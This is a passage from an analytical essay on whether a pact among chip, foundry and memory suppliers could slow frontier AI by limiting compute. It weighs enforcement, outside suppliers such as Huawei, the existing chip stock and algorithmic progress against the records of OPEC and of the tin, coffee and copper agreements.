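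Cutting off a cheating firm's supplies is a more credible threat. If TSMC stopped making chips for a designer that broke the pact, it would lose little while the shortage lasted, because other designers would take the capacity. But it might have to break a contract to do so. Nobody could punish TSMC in the same way if it cheated. If a memory maker cheated, Nvidia could retaliate only by refusing memory that it badly needs and in many cases has already promised to buy.

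Suppliers could also punish the laboratory. A no-sale list like Nvidia's stops future deliveries but leaves the buyer with the chips it already has. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss a stronger measure called offline licensing, in which a chip performs a fixed number of operations and then stops or slows down until its owner gets a new licence. They think suppliers could introduce a version within a year through firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. A well-funded laboratory might be able to tamper with it or forge a licence.

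Each supplier could also deposit money with a third party and forfeit it for cheating. The deposits would have to be very large, because a single one-gigawatt order can bring Nvidia about $30 billion in gross profit. The penalty would also have to come early enough to prevent the harm, because a laboratory keeps the model once a training run is finished, whereas an oil producer that exceeds its quota one year can pump less the next. A 72-day run might be over before quarterly shipment figures revealed it. A cloud company could notice it during the run, unless the laboratory owned the data centre.

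## Could outsiders and better algorithms undo the limit?

Even if every member of a pact complied, frontier laboratories might still get around the limit. They could buy chips from suppliers outside the pact, rent chips that other companies already own, or find ways to train better models on the same hardware.

### Suppliers outside the pact

A cartel's fringe consists of the suppliers that have not joined. When the cartel cuts back and the price rises, the fringe has a reason to expand, as oil producers outside OPEC did. Suppose the fringe has a share f of the market and raises its output by η% when the price rises by 1%. If e is the elasticity of demand for the whole market, the elasticity for the cartel's own output is

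(e + f × η)/(1 − f)

Suppose, with invented values, that e is 1 and η is 2. With a fringe of 10%, the cartel faces an elasticity of 1.33 and earns the most when its margin is 75% of the price. If the fringe grows to 30%, the elasticity rises to 2.29 and the best margin falls to 44%, so the cartel has less to gain from restricting supply.

If a pact covered 90% of the market and its members halved their sales, suppliers outside it would have to grow to 5.5 times their current output to replace the withheld chips. That would take nearly two years at the pace the whole market has been growing. But a safety cap could fail much sooner, because the outside suppliers would already be making enough chips to equip several frontier projects.

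If Nvidia alone restricted supply, the suppliers outside the limit would include Google and Amazon, which account for most of the AI computing power that Nvidia does not supply, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were enough for about ten projects of 200,000 H100-equivalents each. But a limit set by TSMC or the three memory makers would cover Google's and Amazon's in-house chips, as well as any new ones that laboratories commissioned.

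The limit would not reach Huawei, whose chips come from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C accelerators in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies (single pieces of silicon) across the Ascend range. A 910C contains two dies and has about four-fifths of an H100's theoretical speed. If all the dies performed as well as those in the 910C, Huawei would produce about 640,000 H100-equivalents. That is 5% of the computing power sold worldwide in 2025 and probably about 2% of the much larger amount sold in 2026, though newer Ascend chips may be faster.

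In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Its chairman Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, a claim based on Huawei's own data (ServerNews, 2026, *Глава Huawei*). Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Huawei and its rival Cambricon to gain the most as Chinese buyers turn away from Nvidia and AMD. But because the Chinese market is short of chips, even a large share of it is not many chips. Memory is another obstacle, since China's CXMT does not yet appear among the main suppliers of HBM.

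Export controls have both helped and hindered Huawei. They took its strongest competitor out of the Chinese market, leaving Huawei with customers who might have preferred Nvidia and whose purchases now fund Huawei's research. But controls also keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, which is probably the main reason Huawei cannot make enough chips. A cartel that raised prices worldwide could help Huawei further by letting it win customers in countries where Nvidia now outsells it, provided Huawei had chips to spare. The cartel would still depend on governments to keep advanced machines away from Chinese factories.

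### How far behind are the outsiders?

OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to train on Huawei's chips, for legal and political reasons, so Chinese supply mainly affects Chinese laboratories. These have stayed close to the frontier with far less compute. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

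Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling imply that all of China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million. If such a severe shortage delays Chinese developers by only a few months, a limit on American laboratories might not slow them much either.

The comparison understates the importance of compute. Followers can copy published methods and train on the output of leading models, so they need less compute than the leading laboratories. The leaders also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is wider than three months. If a limit held the leaders back, the followers would have less to copy.

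### Chips already in use

Even if suppliers stopped increasing their sales, the world's stock of chips would keep growing, at a rate that depends on how quickly sales had grown before. Epoch AI estimates that sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

Suppose sales have always grown 2.5-fold a year. If s is the current yearly rate of sales, the rate at any past or future time t is s × exp(g × t), where g = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92. Adding up all past sales gives an installed stock of s/g. If sales now stop growing, owners still add s every year, so the time they need to double the stock is

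(s/g) ÷ s = 1/g ≈ 1.09 years, or about 13 months

With no limit, the stock would double in about nine months, so freezing the rate of sales would delay the next doubling by only four months. That estimate assumes no chips are retired. If owners scrapped a fifth of their chips each year, doubling under the freeze would take about 15 months.

Actual sales figures lead to nearly the same estimate. During 2025, suppliers sold about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the world's stock. With sales growing 2.5-fold over the year, the annual rate would have reached about 20 million by December, enough to double the stock in a year.

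| Sales from now on | Stock after 1 year (today = 1) | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| Stay at the current rate | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Fall by half | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Stop | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A laboratory could also take a larger share of the existing chips. If OpenAI outbid other users and raised its share from 10–15% to half, its compute would grow about fourfold, enough to offset roughly one year of restraint at its recent pace of growth. But it would need cloud companies willing to rent it the machines, so a pact that included them could prevent most of this increase.

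### Doing more with the same compute

Better algorithms are harder to block, because suppliers have no part in them. Belfield favours governing AI through compute, but conceded in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that the approach would be much less compelling if algorithms or distributed training improved significantly.

Algorithmic progress means that developers need fewer resources to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* measures it with a formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token of a text:

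L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again the numbers of weights and training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, and researchers estimate A, B, α and β from experiments. A better algorithm lowers the loss as more weights or data would. A run's effective compute is its actual FLOP multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency doubles, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, can do what once took 10^27 FLOP.

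Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts it at around 400%, which is fivefold if taken literally. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold gains.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found a much lower rate. They trained small models with every combination of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But their largest runs were a fifty-millionth the size of Grok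 4's, and frontier laboratories also have secret methods.

A laboratory with a fixed compute budget would have ten times as much effective compute after about three and a half years at the rate Patel and Han found, 17 months at Ball's rate, and 12 months at the rumoured rate. To hold capability steady, suppliers would therefore have to keep lowering a cap set in FLOP, by 80% every year at Ball's rate.

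### Is progress speeding up?

In November 2026 OpenAI released pretraining loss figures for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity, a standard way to express loss, had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

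These figures alone do not give an efficiency rate, because a larger training run also lowers the loss. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time, using compute it already had. On this view, the jump was mostly catching up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's own range is also wide, from four to ten times faster depending on how METR fits the trend, and that two broader indices of capability show no similar break.

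Those indices also count what models learn after pretraining. In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer has a model attempt tasks and adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to RL. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of its progress in that period must have come from later stages of training.

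A compute cartel may have limited power to slow AI progress, because progress doesn't depend on compute alone. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when growth in new computing capacity had already slowed from its 2023 peak. *METR Time Horizons* concludes that progress depends less on compute than people had believed, because companies can discover methods such as RL that add capability for a fraction of the total training compute.

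However, some of that gain came from using more compute to run models. Developers began letting models reason at length before answering at about the same time as they expanded RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that RL training has not focused on such restricted conditions. The extra compute that reasoning takes would count toward a cap on all the compute a laboratory receives, but not toward a cap on the FLOP in a training run.

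In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes using loss to set shared safety standards. A limit on loss would account for better pretraining algorithms. But it would leave out RL, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Chip suppliers also could not enforce such a limit, since only the laboratory training a model knows its loss.

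### Does finding better algorithms take compute?

Algorithmic progress might also slow under a limit if researchers needed more and more compute to test their ideas. Small experiments suggest they can do a lot without more compute. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Competitors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, according to METR's analysis as summarised in 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*.

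But some ideas yield large gains only in large training runs. Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A company whose compute keeps growing may therefore overestimate how fast its training efficiency would improve if its compute were fixed.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But if the company used its new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, and the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, the gain at fixed compute is only 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that the real discrepancy is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and their compute does not grow much in that time.

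Patel and Han give another reason to expect a slowdown. They think better model designs were valuable mainly because they let developers use much more compute without training breaking down. That kind of research would be worth less to a laboratory that could not get more chips.

OpenAI uses only a small share of its research compute for final training runs, which also suggests that experiments matter. If a laboratory with a fixed supply of compute gave up experiments to make its next final run larger, it would probably find fewer improvements for the model after that.

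### How much delay could a limit buy?

An imperfect limit can still be worth having. A delay of a few months may help if researchers need time to learn how to control more capable systems, or if legislators need time to pass a law. Amodei thinks a year or two would be very valuable.

Suppose a limit lasts two years, and a laboratory's compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales. If algorithmic efficiency also improves fivefold a year, the laboratory's effective compute would normally grow 12.5-fold a year. With its compute frozen, its effective compute grows only 25-fold over the two years. It would otherwise have reached that level in about 15 months, so the limit delays it by about nine months.

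| Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay if chip sales stay flat | Delay if the laboratory's compute is frozen | Delay if the freeze also halves the pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 6 months | 14 months | 19 months |
| 5-fold | 4 months | 9 months | 16 months |
| 10-fold | 3 months | 7 months | 15 months |

Flat sales cause little delay because the installed stock keeps growing, and the estimates in that column assume that the laboratory keeps its share of that stock. A freeze on named laboratories works better. At fivefold gains, it would delay a laboratory that had been growing as fast as OpenAI by about 11 months instead of nine. Larsen and Dean estimate a similar delay, about a year, from a cap on the share of compute that goes to improving models. All of these figures are rough, and effective compute is only a proxy for capability.

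The slowdown might also arrive late. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years after growth in compute does. A two-year limit could then end before it had much effect.

Laboratories outside the limit could shorten the delay further. If Chinese developers three months behind kept their present pace, they would take three months to reach the level the leaders had reached when the limit began, then move ahead while the leaders were still held back. They would probably slow down too, because they would have fewer new models to copy and too few chips, but a pact that restrained only American laboratories would not guarantee that.

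Some of the lost progress might return quickly once the limit ended. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that laboratories could use the time under a pretraining limit to find better training methods. They would presumably apply those methods as soon as they could. If gw's account of OpenAI is right, something like this has already happened, with two years of delayed pretraining progress reaching its models within about six months.

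AI systems that can do AI research would shorten any delay. Davidson describes a ratio, r, of the growth in algorithmic efficiency to the growth in the research effort behind it. If r is above 1 once AI has automated that research, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, even with no new chips. In Davidson's illustrative chart, progress then accelerates sharply within five to eight months. A nine-month delay would matter far more before that point than after it.

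## What does OPEC's record show?

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has existed for 66 years. Its member governments announce limits on how much oil they will produce, but economists still disagree about how much those limits matter.

### From the first price rises to the crash of 1986

Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded OPEC in 1960. They modeled it on the Texas Railroad Commission, according to Colgan's *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). The Commission was a state regulator that limited how much oil companies in Texas could pump. By the early 1960s it limited them to 27% of the state's maximum capacity, down from 76% in 1951, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University. Texas could punish companies that disobeyed, but OPEC had no such power over governments. Until the 1970s, Western oil companies made most of the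 production decisions in OPEC's member countries.

In October 1973 OPEC voted to raise its posted price, the nominal price on which oil companies paid taxes and royalties, by 70%. The next day several Arab producers imposed an embargo on the United States for supporting Israel in the Yom Kippur War, though Colgan (2013) notes that the two decisions were not formally linked. The posted price rose from $2.90 a barrel in mid-1973 to $11.65 by December. The Iranian revolution set off another price surge in 1979. OPEC owes much of its reputation to the 1970s, when it had no production quotas.

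High prices encouraged drilling in places such as Alaska and the North Sea, and consumers burned less oil. In 1982 OPEC introduced formal quotas. Saudi Arabia at first refused a quota and acted as the swing producer, cutting its own output to support the price while other members sold more than they had agreed. Saudi production fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 2.5 million in the summer of 1985. The country then gave up the role and lowered its prices to win back customers. By the middle of 1986 oil had dropped from nearly $30 a barrel to about $10.

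Griffin and Neilson found that Saudi Arabia followed a tit-for-tat strategy after the crash, rewarding members that held back output and disciplining those that did not (cited in Smith 2003, *Inscrutable OPEC?*).

### OPEC+ and the record cut

Between mid-2014 and early 2016, as American companies extracted more oil from shale, the price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel to below $30. In December 2016 OPEC enlisted Russia and ten other producers in a joint cut of about 1.8 million barrels a day, and the wider group became OPEC+. The United States did not join, and by 2019 it had raised its crude production by about 3.5 million barrels a day, almost twice the size of the cut.

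In March 2020, as the pandemic was destroying demand, Russia refused to cut production further. Saudi Arabia responded by flooding the market, starting a price war that lasted about a month. In April OPEC+ agreed to withdraw 9.7 million barrels a day, roughly a tenth of world supply and the largest cut in its history. President Trump, who wanted to protect American producers, helped broker the deal. Countries that exceeded their quotas, such as Iraq and Nigeria, promised deeper cuts later to compensate, much as the citric acid makers had done. But lockdowns had reduced demand so much that producers would have had to shut many wells anyway, so the cut is weaker evidence of restraint than its size suggests.

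### The strains of 2026

OPEC+'s recent discipline is hard to judge because war has disrupted production. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz slowed. Brent crude, the international benchmark, has since traded between $72 and $114 a barrel. Seven countries (Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq, Kuwait, Kazakhstan, Algeria and Oman) coordinate voluntary output changes on top of the wider group's targets. They have left those targets unchanged since September and announced none for 2027 when they met on 29 November, according to the Associated Press's *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026).

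EconoTimes' *OPEC+ Keeps December Oil Production Requirements at September 2026 Levels* (2026) reports that most Gulf members were pumping less than their targets allowed at the beginning of November. Measured against the targets, that is excellent compliance, but the war was at least partly responsible for the low output.

OPEC+ plans to base each country's 2027 baseline, the starting point for its quota, on an assessment of its maximum sustainable capacity (EconoTimes' *Seven OPEC+ Producers End Meeting Without Disclosing 2027 Oil Targets*, 2026). This gives every member a reason to build extra wells to raise its quota, even though the group will then ask it to leave them unused. The method may still seem fairer than using old production figures.

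OPEC is losing members too. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had announced its departure by May (Petroleum Economist). It had invested heavily in capacity that its quota did not let it use, and in 2021 it held up an OPEC+ deal until the others agreed to raise its baseline. *The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit* (Atkinson, 2026) also describes years of growing tension before the break. In August, Venezuela was considering leaving (Oil & Gas 360's *Venezuela weighs OPEC exit as producer group faces growing fragmentation*, 2026).

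Iraq, a founding member, asked for a higher production ceiling in November. After a dispute with Saudi Arabia, it was considering suspending its membership or leaving, according to Lenta.ru's *Одно из государств — членов ОПЕК захотело покинуть картель* (2026). The Trump administration has encouraged Iraq and Venezuela to consider leaving and has barred Venezuela from paying its dues, according to УНН's *США закликали Венесуелу та Ірак вийти з ОПЕК*. On 4 December, OPEC's secretary general, Haitham Al Ghais, denied rumours of withdrawals and said the organisation was not weakening, according to the Thai news site RYT9.

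### Do members obey their quotas?

OPEC members have usually exceeded their quotas. Colgan compared monthly production with quotas from 1982 to 2009 and found that the group as a whole exceeded its quota 96% of the time. On average, the nine main members exceeded their quotas by 10%, or 1.8 million barrels a day, which was more than Libya's output in 2009. Colgan acknowledges that Smith, using data for a different period, put the average excess at only 4%. Algeria was over its quota in every month, Saudi Arabia in 82% of months, and Iran, which complied most often, in 72%. When a country did stay within its quota, it was often because of a strike or an accident.

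Colgan ran three other tests. If quotas guided production, changing a quota should change output, but quota changes explained less than 2% of the month-to-month variation in the nine members' output. Joining OPEC should also slow a country's production growth, but on average, new members' output grew about as fast in the five years after they joined as in the five years before.

The last test compared the depletion rates of 42 countries from 1980 to 2010. A country's depletion rate is the share of its proven reserves that it pumps each year. OPEC members' rates were about four percentage points lower than other countries'. But a country with a lot of oil per person has less need to pump it quickly, and a country with a poor investment climate may be unable to. Once Colgan controlled for these and other factors, the gap shrank to 0.7 points and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

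Colgan concludes that "OPEC sets easy goals and fails to meet even those", and that its real benefit to members is political. For example, membership is associated with receiving more foreign ambassadors. The Cato Institute (2023) similarly calls OPEC "more a political club than an effective oil cartel".

Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations was impressed by the finding that quotas and monthly output are only weakly linked, but not by the before-and-after comparison, because a country may join OPEC when its production is already rising quickly.

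### Looking for cooperation in the data

The obvious way to detect a cartel is to compare the price with the cost of producing one more barrel, but Smith shows how little this can reveal about oil. Suppose Saudi Arabia uses its market power alone, with 12% of the world market, which was roughly its historical average. Smith assumes an elasticity of 0.5 for world demand and 0.3 for everyone else's supply. The formula for a cartel with a fringe then gives

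(0.5 + 0.88 × 0.3)/0.12 ≈ 6.4

as the elasticity of demand for Saudi oil. At that elasticity the most profitable price is only about 19% above cost, while estimates of the cost have a typical error of about 50%. A standard statistical test would detect the market power about one time in ten.

Smith therefore looked at how often a country's output moved in the opposite direction to the rest of its group's. Among competitive producers, this should happen about half the time by chance. It would happen more often in a perfectly efficient cartel, which would keep shifting production to whichever member could pump most cheaply. A cartel that struggles to reach agreement would make fewer of these shifts, because each one reopens negotiations over members' shares.

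In monthly data from 1973 to 2001, an OPEC member's output moved in the opposite direction from the rest of the group's output 33.0% of the time, compared with 45.8% for producers outside OPEC. Iraq's figure was 30.8% while it had a quota and 50% after it left the quota system in 1998. Smith concludes that OPEC cooperates, but as a "bureaucratic cartel" that changes course slowly. Its members revised their quotas every 7.6 months on average.

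OPEC members' output might move together even without coordination, because countries with spare capacity can all respond to a rise in demand at once, while producers already at full capacity cannot. But spare capacity is a sign that some producer is holding back output. Smith's test also doesn't show whether OPEC's cooperation raised prices.

In *Testing for the cartel in OPEC*, Almoguera, Douglas and Herrera (2011) adapted the Green and Porter model, in which cartels alternate between restraint and price wars, to a group that faces outside competitors. They found both kinds of period between 1974 and 2004, with measurably higher prices when members colluded. Averaged over the 30 years, though, OPEC's members behaved like producers who each chose their own output without an agreement, like the firms in the four-firm example after the cartel collapses.

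Mendoza del Toro (2022), in *OPEP*, extended the analysis to 2021 and classified 49% of quarters as collusive. Collusion was almost continuous until 1985 and less frequent afterwards, and it raised prices by roughly 30%. The model describes OPEC's conduct with a single number, θ:

price × (1 − s × θ/e) = marginal cost

Here s is OPEC's share of world production and e is the elasticity of world demand. If members compete until the price falls to cost, θ is 0. If each chooses its output independently, θ is about 0.07, and if they act as one firm facing outside competitors, it is 1. The estimate of θ was 0.04, with a standard error of 0.06. That rules out a fully united cartel but cannot distinguish between the two kinds of competition. However, the model implies that more oil from outside OPEC increases demand for OPEC's own oil, the opposite of what one would expect.

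### Cheap oil left in the ground

An efficient industry would generally extract its cheapest oil first. Over several decades, production cost about $3 a barrel at Ghawar, the giant Saudi field, $12 at Norwegian offshore fields and $24 in the Bakken shale of North Dakota, all in 2014 dollars. Yet in 2014 Saudi Arabia was depleting its active fields at close to half the average rate for fields outside OPEC.

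Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, in *(Mis)Allocation, Market Power, and Global Oil Extraction* (2019), measured what this pattern cost the world. They used data on 13,248 fields from 1970 to 2014 to calculate the lowest cost at which the industry could have produced the same amount of oil. Extraction cost $2,499 billion, which was $744 billion more than this minimum. They attribute $105 billion to $163 billion of the excess (14.1% to 21.9%) to market power. Most of the rest probably came from taxes, politics and wars.

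The calculation holds total output fixed, so it leaves out whatever consumers lost through higher prices. Slow depletion also does not prove that OPEC coordinated anything, since a rich government may want to save some oil for later.

### How both sides can be partly right

A cartel can tolerate substantial cheating. If every member of the four-firm cartel exceeds its quota by 10%, total output rises from 40 units to 44, still far below the 64 they would sell without an agreement. Their joint profit falls only from 1,600 to 1,584. Members may also expect some cheating and set lower quotas to allow for it. Colgan accepts that frequent breaches are weak evidence for this reason, and relies more on the comparison of depletion rates.

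Output can also stay low without any agreement. If three of the four firms can make only 10 units each and the large one sells the 25 that earn it the most profit, total output is 55 and the price is 45, more than twice the cost. The oil market looks somewhat like this. The Cato Institute notes that some small OPEC members run close to full capacity almost all the time. Saudi Arabia has usually kept a lot of spare capacity.

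Colgan does not deny that Saudi Arabia has market power of its own. Saudi Arabia's depletion rate was 1.6 points lower than the other factors predicted, but the gap was not quite statistically significant. Controlling for reserves per person may also hide some deliberate restraint, because the countries with the most oil per person often have the most to gain from supporting the price.

But Saudi Arabia cannot afford to hold up the price alone for long. With Smith's elasticities, a 10% cut in its output would raise the world price by only about 1.6%, so its revenue would fall by nearly 9%. It needs other large producers to cut output too, and they have only sometimes done so. A few big exporters can therefore keep output below the competitive level in some years while most members ignore their quotas.

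### How compute differs from oil

OPEC's members can bargain openly because they are governments, and American courts have declined to apply antitrust law to them. Nvidia, Google and Amazon could not bargain this way without legal permission. With permission, though, they could sign contracts that a court would enforce, whereas no court could make the UAE stay in OPEC. They would also have to renegotiate faster than OPEC, which has taken an average of 7.6 months to revise its quotas. At their recent pace, chip sales measured in computing power would rise by almost 80% in that time.

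When Kazakhstan pumps too much oil, Saudi Arabia can act as a swing producer and pump less to keep the price where OPEC wants it. Nvidia could play the same role for compute, since it has a much larger share of its market than Saudi Arabia has of oil, but this would be of little use in a safety pact. If Google used more TPUs than its quota allowed to train a new Gemini model, Nvidia could keep the world's total compute constant by selling fewer chips to OpenAI, but Google's training run would still go ahead.

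OPEC benefits from selling a simple product. Crude varies in quality, but traders can adjust for that, and everyone can see the price change minute by minute. Accelerators vary more, and suppliers sell many of them through private contracts. Unsold chips also become outdated, whereas Saudi Arabia can leave a barrel in the ground for a year and, if the price holds, lose only the interest it would have earned on the proceeds.

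Oil is used up when it is burned, so a cut in production soon reduces consumption. Accelerators work for years, so the stock of compute keeps growing even when sales stop growing.

Saudi Arabia was able to punish other producers in 1986 and 2020 because it had spare capacity that it could bring into production within weeks. Compute suppliers have almost no spare capacity, so they would struggle to do the same. Oil exporters can also end a price war and go back to selling less, but laboratories would keep any chips they bought during one.

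Growing oil production outside OPEC has weakened the group slowly. Non-OPEC output rose from about 27 million barrels a day in the mid-1970s to a peak of 52 million, in Mendoza del Toro's data, and OPEC's market share fell from nearly half to about 40%, then fell further after 2015. With 40% of the market, OPEC could still influence the price. It would take much less cheating to undermine a compute pact. OPEC's main members exceeded their quotas by 10%. If 10% of the accelerators sold in 2025 had gone to laboratories in breach of a cap, they would have been enough for six frontier projects.

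## What happened to other commodity agreements and to the memory-chip cartel?

Governments and companies have tried to control the supply of many commodities besides oil, but most attempts have not lasted as long as OPEC. Several failed for one clear reason, so it is easier to judge whether compute suppliers would face the same problem. The closest precedent is a cartel of memory-chip makers that fixed prices for about four years around 2000.

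### Copper, bauxite and tin

Chile, Peru, Zambia and Zaire formed CIPEC, a council of copper exporters, in 1967. In late 1974 they agreed to cut exports by 10%, and later by 15%, but the price of copper stayed low.

*Gains to Producers from the Cartelization of Exhaustible Resources* (Pindyck, 1976; published as a journal article in 1978) calculated how much exporters of copper, oil and bauxite (the ore of aluminium) could gain from a cartel. For each market, Pindyck found the prices that would earn a perfectly united cartel the most over several decades, and the prices that would result if the same producers competed. Pindyck then compared the total profits in the two cases, discounted at 5% or 10% a year.

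| Cartel | Share of non-Communist production | Cartel profit ÷ competitive profit, at 5% | The same, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC (oil) | about two-thirds | 1.54 | 1.94 |
| International Bauxite Association | 74% | 1.63 | 4.95 |
| CIPEC (copper) | 32% | 1.08 | 1.31 |

With a 5% discount rate, OPEC could nearly triple the price of oil in the first year by selling 17% less than its members would if they competed. CIPEC would have to sell 42% less to raise the copper price by 56%. Other suppliers would replace nearly two-thirds of the copper it withheld, partly by melting down more scrap. Over the first five years CIPEC's members would earn 9% less than if they had competed. Pindyck concludes that market share and the speed at which buyers and outside suppliers respond matter more than the fact that these resources will eventually run out.

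Accelerators already in use resemble scrap copper, because their owners can rent them to a frontier laboratory when new chips become scarce. But a pact that included TSMC or all three makers of high-bandwidth memory would have a much larger market share than CIPEC did.

Bauxite made up only about 8% of the cost of aluminium, so smelters would tolerate a large price rise. But if bauxite rose above about $15.60 a ton, extracting aluminium from clay would be cheaper. The bauxite cartel's members never managed to control output jointly, although Pindyck thought the potential profits were a sufficient incentive to keep the cartel together. Jamaica sharply raised its taxes on bauxite in 1974, then lost business to Australia and Guinea, which belonged to the same association.

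Expectations were high for the commodity agreements set up after the Second World War, when many developing countries depended on a few raw materials with unstable prices (South Centre, 2013). From 1956 the International Tin Council tried to keep the tin price within an agreed range. Its members included importing countries, so tin exporters had the help of some of their customers' governments. The Council could limit exports, and it ran a buffer stock, buying tin when the price was low and selling it when the price was high.

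A buffer stock can smooth out temporary price changes. But if the target price is too high for the market, the stock's manager has to buy a surplus every year. For example, if producers mine 10,000 tonnes more than customers want at £8,500 a tonne, the manager needs £85 million that year, plus interest on any earlier loans.

In the early 1980s, manufacturers were replacing tin with aluminium and plastic, and tin's high price encouraged new mines outside the agreement. Brazil roughly quadrupled its output between 1980 and 1985. Bolivia, a major producer, and the United States, the largest consumer, did not join the last agreement. The exporters that did join cut their shipments by more than a third, and the council's manager kept buying tin with borrowed money.

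On 24 October 1985 the International Tin Council's buffer stock manager told the London Metal Exchange that he could not pay for any more tin. The exchange suspended tin trading, and the price fell by about half over the following months. The council owed banks and brokers about £900 million. British courts held that its member governments were not liable for the debts, but the governments eventually settled for £182.5 million.

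Compute suppliers could not sensibly copy the buffer stock, because tin keeps for decades and unsold accelerators do not.

### Coffee and Texas oil

Importing countries did much more to enforce the coffee agreement. From 1963, with several interruptions, the International Coffee Agreement gave each exporting country a quota for sales to member countries. By the 1980s it had about 50 exporting members and 25 importing ones. Customs officers in the importing countries checked each shipment for a certificate showing that it fell within the exporter's quota, so exporters could not simply sell their surplus in New York or Hamburg.

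The United States paid more for its coffee as a result. It accepted this largely because it feared that low prices would help communists in Latin America, a fear that faded in the late 1980s. Exporters also sold surplus coffee to countries outside the agreement at large discounts, which annoyed American roasters. Central American growers wanted larger quotas because drinkers increasingly preferred their milder beans, but Brazil refused to reduce its share. The members could not agree on new quotas and suspended the quota system in July 1989. The average price fell from about $1.16 a pound in 1988 to 72 cents in 1990 and 53 cents in 1992.

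Frontier laboratories could help suppliers enforce a limit in much the same way if they all refused chips without a certificate. But each would have to give up an advantage over its competitors, whereas coffee drinkers in one importing country lost little if those in another drank more.

By the mid-1990s few such agreements still controlled supply. *International Commodity Control* (Gilbert, 1995) noted that support for them was waning and called producer cartels the main alternative. Gilbert (1996) subtitled *International Commodity Agreements* "An obituary notice". The World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets* says that the agreements did poorly at stabilising prices, but that many evolved into useful industry associations.

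Texas had far too many oil producers for a private cartel. After prospectors discovered the huge East Texas field in 1930, thousands of landowners and small companies drilled into the same reservoir, each wanting to pump the oil before a neighbour did. The price fell from about $1 a barrel to little more than 10 cents in 1931. The Texas Railroad Commission set quotas, but many producers ignored them, and in August 1931 the governor sent in the National Guard to shut the field.

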